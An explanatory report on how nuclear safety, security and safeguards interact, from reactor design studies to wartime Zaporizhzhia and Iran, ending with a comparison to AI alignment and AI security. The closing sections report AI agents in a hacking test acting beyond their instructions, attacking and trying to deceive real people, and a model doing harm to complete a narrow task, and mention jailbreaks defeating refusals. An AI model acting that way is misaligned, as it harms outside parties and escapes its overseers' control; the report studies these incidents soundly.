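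Guards would have only one entrance to defend, and there would be no deliveries of fresh fuel or pool of used fuel for thieves to target. But the turbines would probably still be above ground, where attackers could reach them. The forum also warns that a compact layout may put all the important equipment within reach of one attack. For example, anyone who got down the shaft might be able to destroy both the main cooling system and its backup.

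The design has its most mixed effects on safeguards. A government could not remove fuel without opening the vessel, and inspectors could seal the lid and point a camera at the shaft. But inspectors could not see the fuel, because sodium is opaque. Small reactors also give off little heat, so satellite images may not show whether one is running. In some designs, a government could put uranium targets in the core to make plutonium with little effect on the readings inspectors monitor. The forum concludes that a sealed, long-lived core makes misuse and diversion harder to detect.

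Suppose the safety engineer asks for a second shaft as an escape route. The security manager worries that intruders could get in through it, and the safeguards specialist worries that someone could take fuel out. They might agree on a staircase too narrow for a fuel container, with a door that opens only from inside, an alarm for the guards and a seal for the inspectors. Settling this at the drawing stage would take a few meetings, while making the change after construction would mean digging beside a working reactor.

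If the seal on the vessel broke in the twelfth year, inspectors could not restore their knowledge of the fuel by counting it. The designers would have to give them another way to check it, perhaps by leaving room for a radiation detector beside the vessel. Inspectors would also want to check the fuel before the factory sealed it in, but if the factory were in a nuclear-weapon state, the IAEA might have no routine inspections there. The sealed core makes theft harder, but whether it helps safeguards depends on arrangements that the designer can't make alone.

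### Charting the interactions

A whole plant involves many such choices, so researchers have looked for systematic ways to find them. In 2015, Sanders and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory reviewed the IAEA's model safeguards agreement and additional protocol clause by clause, rating each clause separately for its effect on security and on safety. For example, they marked the inspectors' right to examine a plant's records as a conflict with security but a benefit to safety.

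The method is quick and needs no secret data. But because it starts from safeguards clauses, it compares safeguards with safety and with security, and never compares safety directly with security. The results would therefore omit conflicts such as a locked door that delays an operator, a problem American plants spent years on.

The forum describes another procedure, which DeMuth and Badwan proposed in 2014 for used-fuel stores:

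1. Combine the plant's own material accounting with the IAEA's safeguards measures.
2. Combine safety with security, and separately combine safety with safeguards.
3. Merge the two results into one design.

At every step, the designers check whether a change made for one purpose has damaged another. If so, they revise the change. Safety is in the middle because it has the most complex requirements. The forum considers this and two similar methods only partial solutions, and expects full integration to be difficult.

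### A derailed train

Sandia National Laboratories tried two more ambitious methods on an invented shipment of used fuel. *System Theoretic Frameworks for Mitigating Risk Complexity in the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Williams, Osborn and colleagues, 2017) describes a cask travelling by rail, barge and lorry from a country called Zamau, through Famunda, to Kaznirra. In Zamau, the train derails where 40 feet of track are missing. Agents of a state, posing as terrorists, attack the wreck. If they win, they take enough fuel to obtain one significant quantity of plutonium, replace it with dummy rods, and set off an explosion to make the theft look like terrorism.

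This scenario combines an accident, an attack and a diversion. Analysts normally study each with a different computer program, and the Sandia team had one for radiation doses, one for gun battles and one for the chance of a successful diversion. A fourth program coordinated them. Whenever events could go more than one way, it created a branch for each possibility, gave each branch a probability and adjusted the inputs of the other programs. For instance, a severe derailment increased the release of radiation and injured some guards, so fewer could fight.

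The combined run produced 33,681 branches. The guards won 72% of the time when the local police had received good notice of the shipment and 59% of the time when the police had received little. The highest dose to any one person barely changed, from 83 to 81 rem.

Those figures mostly confirm what a security analyst could have found alone. More interestingly, fire and wreckage around the cask slow the attackers, which gives outside help more time to arrive. In one group of runs without this delay, the guards won 65 of 72 fights. With a 40-second delay, they won all 24. A separate security study would probably have assumed a clear path to the cask, and a separate safety study would have treated the wreckage only as a hazard.

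The evidence for this effect is thin, however. Even if the delay made no difference and the guards won 65 fights in 72 on average, they would win 24 in a row about 9% of the time. The reported combined simulation also linked only the dose and battle programs, so it covered safety and security but not safeguards. The team described how to add the diversion program but presented that program's results separately.

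The second method, system-theoretic process analysis, uses no probabilities. It treats safety, security and safeguards as matters of control, and asks how the people and machines in charge could lose it. The analysts:

1. List the losses they want to avoid, such as deaths, contamination or a broken promise to the IAEA.
2. List the dangerous conditions that could lead to those losses, such as a stopped train or an unknown number of rods in the cask.
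3. Draw a chart of who controls whom, from the IAEA and the government down to the driver and the cask.
4. Take each instruction or action on the chart and ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong, too early or too late, or lasted for the wrong length of time.

The Sandia team did this for six actions, first within one field and then across all three. One action was to use a device that stops the train accelerating once it reaches 55 miles per hour. The safety analysis found one danger, that the device might fail and let the train go too fast. The combined analysis also found that the device might activate too early, leaving the train behind schedule and more exposed to attack. Another action was to open the cask in a sealed building and check its contents. The safety analysis covered only the release of radiation, while the combined analysis also found that an unnecessary check would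 stop the shipment and give someone a chance to get at the fuel.

The combined analysis revealed extra dangers for all six actions. This is partly to be expected, because analysts who look for twelve kinds of danger can hardly find fewer than analysts who look for only some of them. But the examples are real oversights, and drawing the chart exposed others, such as separate emergency plans that gave people conflicting duties after the derailment.

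Process analysis can find problems that nobody expected, but it doesn't show how much they matter. Simulation can rank problems, but only those already written into its rules. Williams and colleagues suggest using process analysis to supply scenarios for simulation.

### A small reactor under attack

A later Sandia study by Williams, Cohn and Osborn, *Security, Safety, and Safeguards (3S) Risk Analysis for Small Modular Reactors*, applied the approach to a hypothetical small reactor. It first tested safety, security and safeguards separately.

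For safety, they simulated a total loss of power. With passive cooling working, the core stayed under water 35 hours longer than in the other cases and nothing escaped. Without it, the first release came only after about 20 hours if the containment was intact.

For security, the study tested four attacks against three levels of protection and counted any breach of the control room as a defeat. At the lowest level, no alarm came early enough for anyone to respond. Guards on site could respond in time at the two higher levels, but police from outside could do so in only two of the 12 combinations of attack and protection, both at the highest level. The study concluded that a plant could not depend on outside forces alone to keep attackers out.

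For safeguards, the used-fuel pool was the most likely place for a diversion. The team estimated that a state using one reactor to make weapons-grade plutonium could get about 22 kg from the first load of fuel, nearly three significant quantities.

Taken together, the safety and security results show that an attacker who takes the control room has not yet damaged the core, and may need most of a day to cause a release. Police who arrive too late to save the control room could therefore still be in time to protect the public. Williams, Cipiti and colleagues similarly argue in their later paper that getting outside forces to a small plant within an hour is hard, but that getting them there within eight hours is much more realistic.

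A smaller guard force is enough only if attackers leave the passive cooling and the containment alone, and attackers who know the plant will not. The guards therefore most need to protect the same equipment that justifies having fewer of them. Williams and colleagues regard this as the only interaction that seriously challenges the industry's claims.

The other interactions were milder. Separating backup equipment protects against both fires and saboteurs, but it complicates the building, so a state could more easily hide a room from inspectors. Storing all the fuel in one place simplifies inspection but gives thieves a better target. Frequent surprise inspections hinder a dishonest employee, but an inspector who learns the plant's defences could become an insider. A competent design team might have noticed most of these interactions without a special method, but a team of only safety engineers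 might not have.

### What stands in the way

The oldest obstacle is that safety, security and safeguards use different measures of risk. Batra and Nelson (2012), in *Safety, Safeguards and Security in Indian Civil Nuclear Facilities*, wanted a rational way to choose between benefits in different fields, and found that nobody had one. Analysts can partly avoid the problem for sabotage by assuming that the attack happens and calculating the chance that it damages the core. A designer can use this result to decide which wall to strengthen, but not whether the money would be better spent on the cooling system.

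Secrecy is another obstacle, because designers cannot plan for a design basis threat without knowing what it is, and governments classify it. Regulators can share it with a company that can protect it, or let the design team work with a generic attacker so that people without security clearance can take part. The generic attacker may be weaker than the one in the classified threat. A company that wants to sell the same reactor in ten countries may also have to design for ten different threats.

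There is also little experience to learn from. The forum warns that new designs may lack enough reliable data for decisions based on calculated risk. One of the few examples in service is the *Akademik Lomonosov*, a Russian floating plant that Williams and Osborn describe as a direct challenge to existing norms in all three fields. It began supplying the Arctic town of Pevek in December 2019. Batra and Nelson found no case in which joint planning had demonstrably saved money over a plant's life, and the newer studies still describe savings as potential.

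In February 2024 about 75 specialists met in Albuquerque for a workshop, which Williams, Lawrence and colleagues describe in *A Path Toward Leveraging the Benefits of Safety, Security, and (International) Safeguards*. The obstacle participants mentioned most was a lack of regulations on how the fields should work together. It accounted for eight of 22 responses after the session on safety and security, and four of 11 after the session on all three. The numbers are small, but the result makes sense, since a company has little reason to pay for a joint analysis that no regulator requires.

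### Early reviews and American rules

No safeguards agreement requires a company to consult the IAEA while it is still designing a reactor. A state with a comprehensive agreement must send preliminary design information once it decides to build or authorise a plant, when major changes may already be expensive. The IAEA therefore encourages earlier, voluntary talks. It has worked with several member states to identify the safeguards problems of small reactors, and in September 2023 it held a workshop on designing them for safety, security and safeguards. Developers in nuclear-weapon states may need this help most, because they may know little about the inspections their foreign customers have to accept.

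Canada and Britain offer reviews before a company applies for a licence. Canada's covers 19 topics, one of which combines robustness, safeguards and security. Britain's began with safety and security and now includes safeguards. Rolls-Royce SMR, a British developer, has organised its paperwork to match. Its *Generic Security Report* is a chapter of a single case covering environment, safety, security and safeguards. A shared document makes contradictions easier to find, though it does not prove that the specialists changed one another's designs.

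The United States wrote its licensing rules for large water-cooled reactors. Some requirements, such as a fixed number of armed responders, could make a small plant uneconomic, so developers expected to ask for exemptions. In 2021 the NRC was drafting separate rules for advanced reactors. As Williams and colleagues described the draft, a developer would have more freedom over security if it could show that no accident or sabotage would cause a dose above a set limit at the site boundary. The developer could then save money on guards by improving the reactor's cooling system, but only if its safety and security analysts worked through the possible attacks together.

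The separate rules for advanced designs, in force by 2026, also apply section 73.58, the duty to check changes for harm to safety and security, although the NRC has proposed deleting that section. Section 73.58 does not mention IAEA safeguards, so an American company could comply with it fully and still have to redesign its reactor for a customer abroad.

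## 2022 to 2026: war at nuclear sites

On 24 February 2022 Russian troops invading Ukraine took over the Chernobyl site. On 4 March they took the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest nuclear power station in Europe. They left Chernobyl at the end of March but still held Zaporizhzhia in November 2026. Armies had attacked nuclear sites before, mostly to stop a weapons programme. Fedchenko (2023), in *Nuclear Security During Armed Conflict*, finds no earlier military attack on a large working power plant with a substantial stock of used fuel.

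The rules for safety, security and safeguards made little provision for war at nuclear sites. Security planners prepare for thieves and terrorists rather than armies. The 1967 American rule exempted reactor designers from considering enemy attack. Safeguards inspectors assume that a government controls its own plants.

A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on nuclear power plants that could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. A plant may lose this protection if it regularly and directly supplies significant power to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to stop that supply. European regulators consider the rule outdated because it does not deal with a long occupation, according to ENSREG's *Nuclear Safety in the context of Armed Conflicts*. Legal staff of the Red Cross read the law as requiring whoever controls a plant to keep it safe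 and secure, and to shut it down if they cannot. Under this reading, the duty falls on the occupying army, which does not know the plant.

### Zaporizhzhia under occupation

Ukrainian staff kept running the reactors at Zaporizhzhia, but within days Ukraine told the IAEA that the plant's managers needed the Russian commander's approval for any action, even a technical one. In October 2022 Russia declared the plant its property, and in February 2024 it barred workers who still had contracts with Energoatom, the Ukrainian operator. The plant now had something like the single chain of command that the IAEA's safety group had recommended in 2010, but an army officer headed it.

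The soldiers also took over guarding the plant. A garrison can keep out thieves, but it gives the other side a reason to shoot at the site. In September 2022 IAEA staff saw military lorries parked in the turbine halls of two reactors, and they later reported mines between the plant's inner and outer fences. Mines that may stop an intruder also endanger repair crews who have to cross the same ground.

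The war also restricted inspectors' access to the Zaporizhzhia plant. Its safeguards cameras stopped sending data to Vienna for periods in spring 2022, and no IAEA team reached the plant until September. The agency has kept staff there since, but the Russian side decides which rooms they may enter. When Ukraine warned in July 2023 of possible explosives on the reactor roofs, the team waited about a month for permission to inspect them. It found no explosives, but because of the delay it could not determine whether any had been there when Ukraine gave the warning.

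The most persistent problem has been the plant's electricity supply. A reactor of this size gives off about 200 megawatts of heat immediately after shutdown, and its cooling pumps need power from outside the plant or from diesel generators. The operators had shut down all six reactors by 10 September 2022, and the fuel now produces far less heat, which has probably been the plant's best protection.

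On 25 November 2026 the Zaporizhzhia plant lost its last outside power line, reportedly because of fighting. It was the 28th such loss of the war, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). Four of the 19 emergency generators started automatically. To save diesel, the staff switched two off, stopped heating the site and shut down the pumps that cool the reactors, restarting them only when the water got too warm. These measures left the plant with enough fuel for more than ten days. Unit 1 at Fukushima, which had been running until the earthquake, had about three hours.

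### The seven pillars

On 2 March 2022, two days before the capture of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, gave its board seven conditions that any nuclear site needs in wartime. The agency aligned these "indispensable pillars" with its safety standards and security guidance, according to its *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine*. The table groups them by main purpose.

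| Pillar | Belongs to | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reactors, fuel ponds and waste stores stay physically intact | Both | A breach can release radiation and let people reach the material |
| 2. All safety and security equipment works | Both | The wording covers each |
| 3. Staff can do their safety and security duties and decide without undue pressure | Both | Operators and guards both need it |
| 4. The site has secure power from the grid | Mainly safety | Pumps need it, though alarms and cameras do too |
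| 5. Supplies and transport reach the site without interruption | Mainly safety | Diesel and spare parts keep the cooling going |
| 6. Radiation monitoring and emergency arrangements work | Safety | They limit the harm from a release |
| 7. The site can communicate reliably with its regulator and others | Both | Either an accident or an attack may require outside help |

No pillar covers security alone, and none mentions safeguards. The omission of safeguards is easier to explain, because Ukraine had already accepted inspections in a binding agreement, while the agency had no such agreement on safety or security. The list is useful because it describes safety and security in terms that a diplomat or a general can follow. A safety standard for cooling pumps and a guide to guard training would have been much harder to present to the Security Council.

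The pillars describe a safe and secure plant but set no rules for armies. In May 2023 Grossi therefore added five principles for Zaporizhzhia, under which Russia and Ukraine were not to attack the plant, fire from it or use it as a base for heavy weapons, and were to keep its outside power available. Neither the pillars nor the principles are legally binding. The IAEA counts both countries as supporters of both lists, but the plant's power lines have still failed.

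### What the agency could do without force

The IAEA has contributed most at Zaporizhzhia by mediating between the two sides. By January 2026 it had negotiated four local ceasefires, during which crews made five repairs to power lines. The sixth ceasefire, in June, was for the main 750-kilovolt line, which had been out of use for more than two months. The damage was on top of high pylons across the front line in the Dnipro River, and both armies had to agree on exact times and coordinates. The crews completed the repair, but the line could not return to service because a substation 100 km away was damaged, as World Nuclear News' *Substation damage delaying operation of repaired Zaporizhzhia power line, says IAEA* (2026) reported. In November the line was still out of service and the agency was seeking a ninth ceasefire.

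The agency also keeps staff at all five Ukrainian nuclear power sites. Their work shows the advantage of having safety and security in one department, since the same mission may have to assess a pump, a fence and a report of a drone. Other teams have visited electrical substations, including ten on one mission in early 2026. Substations are not usually considered nuclear sites, and the agency was careful to describe the visits as within its mandate. The visits gave governments an outside account of the damage, which matters when each army blames the other.

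The IAEA could not order soldiers out of a turbine hall, remove mines or stop anyone from firing at a pylon. In a study of Zaporizhzhia, the DiXi Group (2026) calls for binding international rules with enforcement, a wider mandate for the IAEA and protection for staff under occupation. The wider mandate and staff protection seem more attainable than enforceable rules, because enforcement would normally fall to the UN Security Council. Russia has a veto there, and so does the United States, which has bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

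### The 2026 debate on power lines

In May 2026 a drone strike exposed the same weakness at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates. The drone damaged an electrical installation outside the plant's inner perimeter, and the plant needed backup diesel power. Radiation levels stayed normal, but the IAEA (2026) considered the strike a serious compromise of safety that had undermined several of the pillars.

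A reporter then asked Grossi whether reactor design standards needed revision. He saw no need for a big overhaul, but he expected a further look at the layout of external power lines because designers had not always allowed for frequent losses of outside power. World Nuclear News' *Military action near nuclear plants puts external power needs in spotlight* (2026) reports his remarks and counts the power losses at Zaporizhzhia. The plant lost outside power for the 17th time a little over four years into the war. The next 11 losses came in less than six months, raising the rate from about one every three months to two a month.

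Frequency matters because generators sometimes fail. Suppose a plant's generators fail to take over once in every 1,000 losses of outside power. If it loses the grid once in ten years, it will black out completely about once in 10,000 years. With two losses a month, the figure becomes

24 × 0.001 = 0.024 a year,

or about once in 42 years. Even this is optimistic if the fighting that cuts the line also stops the diesel lorries.

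Extra power lines would help only if they took different routes to different substations. An army trying to black out a region will attack many lines and substations in the same week, so a designer can't treat their failures as independent. Larger diesel tanks and protected generators may be a better investment for a plant near a possible front, since they do not depend on equipment 100 km away. They would also help after an earthquake, which makes the expense easier to justify in a country that expects no war.

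### Iran: little radiation, missing uranium

Israel attacked several Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The two countries began a second campaign on 28 February 2026. Over the next two months, Iran reported further attacks on the sites at Natanz and Bushehr and on a heavy water plant at Khondab, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Press reports of no "major" strikes on nuclear sites since 2025 are consistent with this, because most of the damage the agency could see in 2026 was to entrances and outlying buildings. The heavy water plant was severely damaged, but the agency does not define it as a nuclear facility.

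In June 2025 the IAEA reported no rise in radiation outside the bombed sites, though uranium compounds had contaminated the inside of a plant at Natanz. Enriched uranium that has never been in a reactor is only weakly radioactive, and the gas used in enrichment is dangerous mainly because it forms a corrosive acid in moist air. The greater danger in 2026 was at Bushehr, Iran's only working power reactor, where an attack damaged a structure about 350 m from the reactor but released no radiation. At the start of the second campaign, the IAEA (2026) had found normal radiation levels in neighbouring countries but could not get an answer from Iran's regulator, so any early warning of an accident might have had to come from abroad.

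**Control of the uranium.** Before the first attack, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% uranium-235, in the form of gas kept in containers. It had verified 432.9 kg of this itself. At 60%, the stock contains

440.9 × 0.6 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235,

or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Iran would have to enrich it further to make the usual kind of weapon.

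Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount of the stock was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Satellite pictures had shown regular traffic at the entrance but not what the vehicles were carrying, so outsiders cannot tell whether the containers are intact, who is guarding them or whether anyone has moved them. That is a security problem as well as a safeguards one. If the people responsible for the stock scattered it to protect it from bombs, more drivers and guards would know where some of it was, and an insider might find it easier to steal a container.

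The agency normally aims to detect the diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, but by November 2026 it had not verified the stock for 17 months.

| Date | What happened to inspections |
|---|---|
| 13 June 2025 | The attacks begin and the IAEA stops work, then withdraws its inspectors for their safety |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on procedures for returning |
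| 20 November 2025 | Iran ends the Cairo agreement after a critical resolution by the agency's board |
| 28 February 2026 | New attacks stop all inspections, including those at undamaged sites |
| 1 to 3 June 2026 | Inspectors return to Bushehr only |
| Late June 2026 | After an interim accord between Iran and the United States, Grossi says that inspectors must have access, while an Iranian minister says there are no plans to grant it |

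As of 19 November 2026, the latest date available, inspectors were still visiting only Bushehr. The IAEA did not even know the location of a fourth enrichment plant, which Iran had declared on 12 June 2025 and the agency had planned to inspect the next day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The inspectors' return would not restore the old certainty. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Grossi would first check whether the seals were intact and whether anything was missing. If 10% of the stock had leaked away or lay under rubble that nobody could search, inspectors would be unable to account for 44 kg of uranium containing about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than one significant quantity. Iran might then be unable to prove that it had not kept enough for a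 bomb, even if it were honest, and could plausibly blame leaks or rubble if it had hidden the material.

### Inspection and targeting

Iran blames the attacks for the deadlock. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports the Iranian government's argument that the United States, as a member of the agency's board, would learn what inspectors found and might use it to choose targets. This is a severe form of the conflict over information that Sanders and colleagues noted in 2015, because inspectors need to know where uranium is stored and an attacker could use the same information to bomb it.

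The argument has some merit for the Isfahan tunnels and the fourth enrichment plant. It is much weaker for the Tehran research reactor, whose location is publicly known and which the 2025 attacks did not damage. The agency even offered to begin examining the fourth plant's design at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran. Iranian officials have also linked access to the lifting of sanctions, so the refusal looks at least partly like bargaining. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call it "stonewalling" and point out that the agency sees no technical reason to stay away.

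The board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing, and passed another resolution in June 2026. That September the four governments proposed completing the procedure that the IAEA's Statute requires after such a finding, which involves reporting the breach to the Security Council, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The Council had already reinstated six resolutions requiring Iran to suspend enrichment. The agency can't confirm whether Iran has done so.

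The IAEA can normally insist on safeguards inspections but needs an invitation to advise on safety or security. War has nearly reversed this, and in both Ukraine and Iran consent has mattered more than legal powers. IAEA experts live at Zaporizhzhia, mainly to monitor safety and security, because Russia and Ukraine both found some use in having them there. In Iran, the agency's inspectors have a treaty right to see the uranium but cannot get access to it.

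### Risks to the inspectors themselves

Safeguards staff used to worry mainly about radiation and broken cameras. In December 2024 a drone hit an IAEA vehicle on the road from Zaporizhzhia and wrecked its rear, but nobody was hurt. When the agency opened its four-yearly safeguards symposium in Vienna on 9 November 2026, it listed "unprecedented safety and security risks" to field work among the changes since the previous symposium, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Massimo Aparo, head of the safeguards department, asked governments and industry to help keep the system resilient.

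The agency can do some of its work remotely. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. But it also carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in person and checked more than 24,000 seals, and satellites cannot replace that work. A camera inside a plant needs electricity, a data link and eventually a technician. When the agency sends inspectors into a war zone, it must therefore plan their routes, shelter and evacuation together with the inspection. It also has to decide how much danger to accept for a single count of uranium, which there was little reason to cover in ordinary safeguards manuals.

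### Would joint planning have helped?

Fedchenko concludes from the war in Ukraine that security needs closer integration with safety and emergency planning. He wants governments to settle in advance what each authority should do in a war, and suggests that the IAEA help write guidance for particular situations. Events at Zaporizhzhia support much of this. One broken power line there was both the result of an attack and the possible start of an accident, and repairing it required engineers, soldiers and diplomats. At Barakah, a crew trained for emergencies dealt with the loss of power even though nobody had expected a drone.

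It is harder to show that organising safety, security and safeguards differently would have changed the main events. Ukraine already had one regulator for all three, and that did not stop an armoured column. INSAG-24 advises that armed forces should consult the operator before acting, which assumes that they are on the operator's side. In Iran, no arrangement of departments would have protected the enrichment plants from American bombs or led the government to open the tunnels.

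Joint planning therefore can't prevent an attack by a state or win access for inspectors, but it can give the staff more time afterwards. The most useful wartime plan would probably settle when to shut the reactors down as a front approaches, who may give that order if the head office cannot be reached, and how much diesel must already be on site. Planners would need both security officials, who know how near the army is, and safety engineers, who know how many days of cooling the fuel still needs.

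## 2016 to 2026: the split between AI alignment and AI security

Research on the dangers of artificial intelligence has also divided into two fields. Alignment researchers try to make a system pursue the intended aims, while security researchers protect it from theft, tampering and attack. Much of the security work protects a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Several authors have compared this division with the nuclear one. Some want the AI fields to work together, as the IAEA's advisers want for nuclear safety and security.

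### Accidents and attackers

Alignment research grew out of worries, from the mid-2000s onwards, about machines far more capable than people. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025), "safety" in those discussions meant protecting humanity from a powerful system with a flaw or a badly chosen goal, even if there was no attacker. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues applied the idea to existing technology in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents in machine learning, such as harmful side effects. A typical accident would be a cleaning robot switching off its own camera because its goal is to see no mess. *Concrete Problems* treated security as a separate but closely related field.

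Security researchers studied how people might deliberately make a system fail. By 2014 they had shown that tiny changes to a picture could make a program misidentify its contents. Other researchers corrupted the data that models learn from, or recovered private records from trained models.

Funding was divided in the same way. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a safety programme at the US National Science Foundation excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, while a Pentagon agency funded that research. The paper also found that Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 language model used "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in reference to attacks on the model.

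Chatbots brought the two fields together. Developers train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, which is alignment work. Users soon found wordings, called jailbreaks, that made it comply anyway. Qi and colleagues explain this as a difference in what each field tries to minimise. If θ stands for the weights and *x* for a request, alignment training lowers the average harm over the requests that developers expect:

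minimise over θ the average of harm(θ, *x*).

A security designer has to assume that an attacker will pick the worst request there is:

minimise over θ the maximum over *x* of harm(θ, *x*).

Suppose filter A lets through one harmful request in 10,000, but a certain phrase always defeats it. Filter B lets through one in 100, and no phrase raises that rate. A is 100 times better against people who simply ask, but an attacker who knows the phrase gets through A every time and through B once in 100 tries. A nuclear saboteur can likewise deliberately cause three failures that would coincide by chance only once in a million years.

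The two aims can also conflict. Training an image classifier on deliberately distorted pictures makes it harder to fool but often less accurate on ordinary ones. Hidden marks in AI-generated text help honest readers recognise it, but a determined person can remove them by rewording the text. Qi and colleagues think lawmakers confuse these two situations when they expect such marks to stop deliberate deception too.

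### Two ways to draw the line

Qi and colleagues want anyone who manages AI risks to cover both safety and security explicitly. They cite the nuclear case as a precedent for the separation, and the 2023 report by the IAEA's advisers as a call for closer cooperation. They worry that if researchers recommend "AI safety" rules and assume that these include security, officials who use the term more narrowly may leave security out. Something similar happened with medical devices. American manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance telling them to consider cybersecurity too, and Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022.

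The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, a co-author of the paper, had studied when the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with its rivals. Safety technology was often easier to share, because explaining a security measure could expose weaknesses in America's own systems. Negotiators also had to define their terms carefully, since Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each use one word for both safety and security. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises Ding's wider finding that the more complex a technology is, the more trust and practical cooperation it takes to share it.

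RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies this history to the United States and China. It cites US cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, which are devices for keeping control over nuclear weapons. Safer Chinese AI might likewise make Americans safer, but technical help could also make Chinese AI more capable. RAND therefore suggests that risk management procedures and incident reports may be safer subjects for cooperation.

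Ding's evidence is about governments and mostly about weapons, and the IAEA's advisers wrote about civil uses of radioactive material. Neither source shows that an AI company would build better systems if its alignment and security teams worked together.

Lin and colleagues argue for a clear boundary based on intent, with AI safety dealing with unintended harm and AI security with deliberate attacks. They use a message from Alice to Bob to show that a tool that works well against accidents may be useless against an attacker. Suppose the message is 417, and Alice adds the last digit of the sum of its digits as a check. The digits add up to 12, so the check digit is 2. If noise on the line changes 417 to 437, Bob calculates a check digit of 4 instead of 2 and notices the error. But an attacker who changes the message to 437 can also change the check digit to 4. To guard against this, Alice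 needs a check that depends on a secret key.

Lin and colleagues nevertheless want mixed teams and a single framework for managing both kinds of risk, so they disagree with Qi and colleagues more about definitions than about organisation. Qi and colleagues define safety as preventing harm that a system does to the world, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. The two groups can therefore classify the same event differently. If a criminal tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code, Lin and colleagues call it a security failure because the criminal meant harm. Qi and colleagues call the manipulation of the chatbot a security failure and the damage the code does a safety matter. The nuclear definitions also depend on intent, so they are closer to those of Lin and colleagues.

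### Britain renames its institute

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to the exclusion of bias.

Two months later, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) made a broader criticism of governments and companies that put security threats ahead of safety hazards. Khlaaf and Myers West, who work at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, argue that this approach would weaken national security because safety and security failures can cause each other. For example, an army that worried only about hackers might adopt a targeting system that made dangerous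 mistakes even when no enemy had interfered with it.

The institute continued its alignment work under the new name. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) describes its methods for testing whether advanced models follow their intended goals. The work it dropped in practice was therefore at the edge of its old remit, in subjects such as bias. The change of name would be hard to express in Chinese, which commonly uses the same word, *anquan*, for both safety and security.

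### The comparison, point by point

Some of the matches below come from published work. Those marked "inferred" come from comparing the definitions, and none of the works discussed here proposes them.

| Nuclear | AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A model does something its developers did not intend | Qi and colleagues, Lin and colleagues |
| Theft of nuclear material | Theft of a model's weights | Proposals that Hatz reviews |
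| Sabotage of a plant | Altered weights or corrupted training data | Inferred |
| IAEA safeguards | Outside verification of what developers or states do | Proposals that Hatz reviews |
| Uranium and plutonium | Advanced AI chips | Proposals that Hatz reviews |
| Insider | A misaligned model with access to a company's systems | Inferred |
| A lock that delays an operator | Training against attacks that lowers ordinary accuracy | Inferred |

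Accidents and unintended behaviour correspond only loosely. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that safety engineers ask whether a system will harm people or the environment in a particular use, whereas alignment researchers ask whether it follows the intended aims. A system can follow those aims and still be unsafe. For example, a hospital might ask a model to shorten its waiting list, and the model might do so by discharging patients as early as the managers' rules allow. If some of them die as a result, the model has still done what the managers intended, and the fault is in their rules. Alignment therefore covers only part of what a nuclear engineer would call safety.

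Safeguards are also an awkward match for AI, because they exist to check governments. Most AI developers are private companies, which a national regulator could inspect without a treaty, much as the NRC inspects American reactors. The comparison with the IAEA applies only when one government wants to know what another government, or a company protected by that other government, is building.

The concepts of theft and sabotage carry over to AI more easily, since spies, criminals and dishonest employees threaten both industries. But unlike nuclear material, an AI model could itself take part in an attack.

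### When the model is the insider

Unlike plutonium, an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision) may look for gaps in the security around it if that would help it finish the task.

In July 2026 AISI found that agents had gone beyond their instructions during a test of their hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), in a small number of the test runs the agents took harmful action against real people and organisations, including trying to deceive them without being told to. The investigators found no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off filters against misuse, as was common in such tests.

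The event fits both sides of the nuclear division between safety and security. It was an accident in that neither the developer nor the tester intended it. But the agents' actions looked like an attack, and security staff discovered them through unusual network traffic. AISI said it was analysing the event from "both a cybersecurity and an AI alignment perspective". In October it published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why the main model, Mythos 5, attempted an attack that nobody had authorised.

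Anthropic, which makes the model, has also investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its systems and traced them to two recurring alignment problems. The model tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it would do harm to complete a narrow task.

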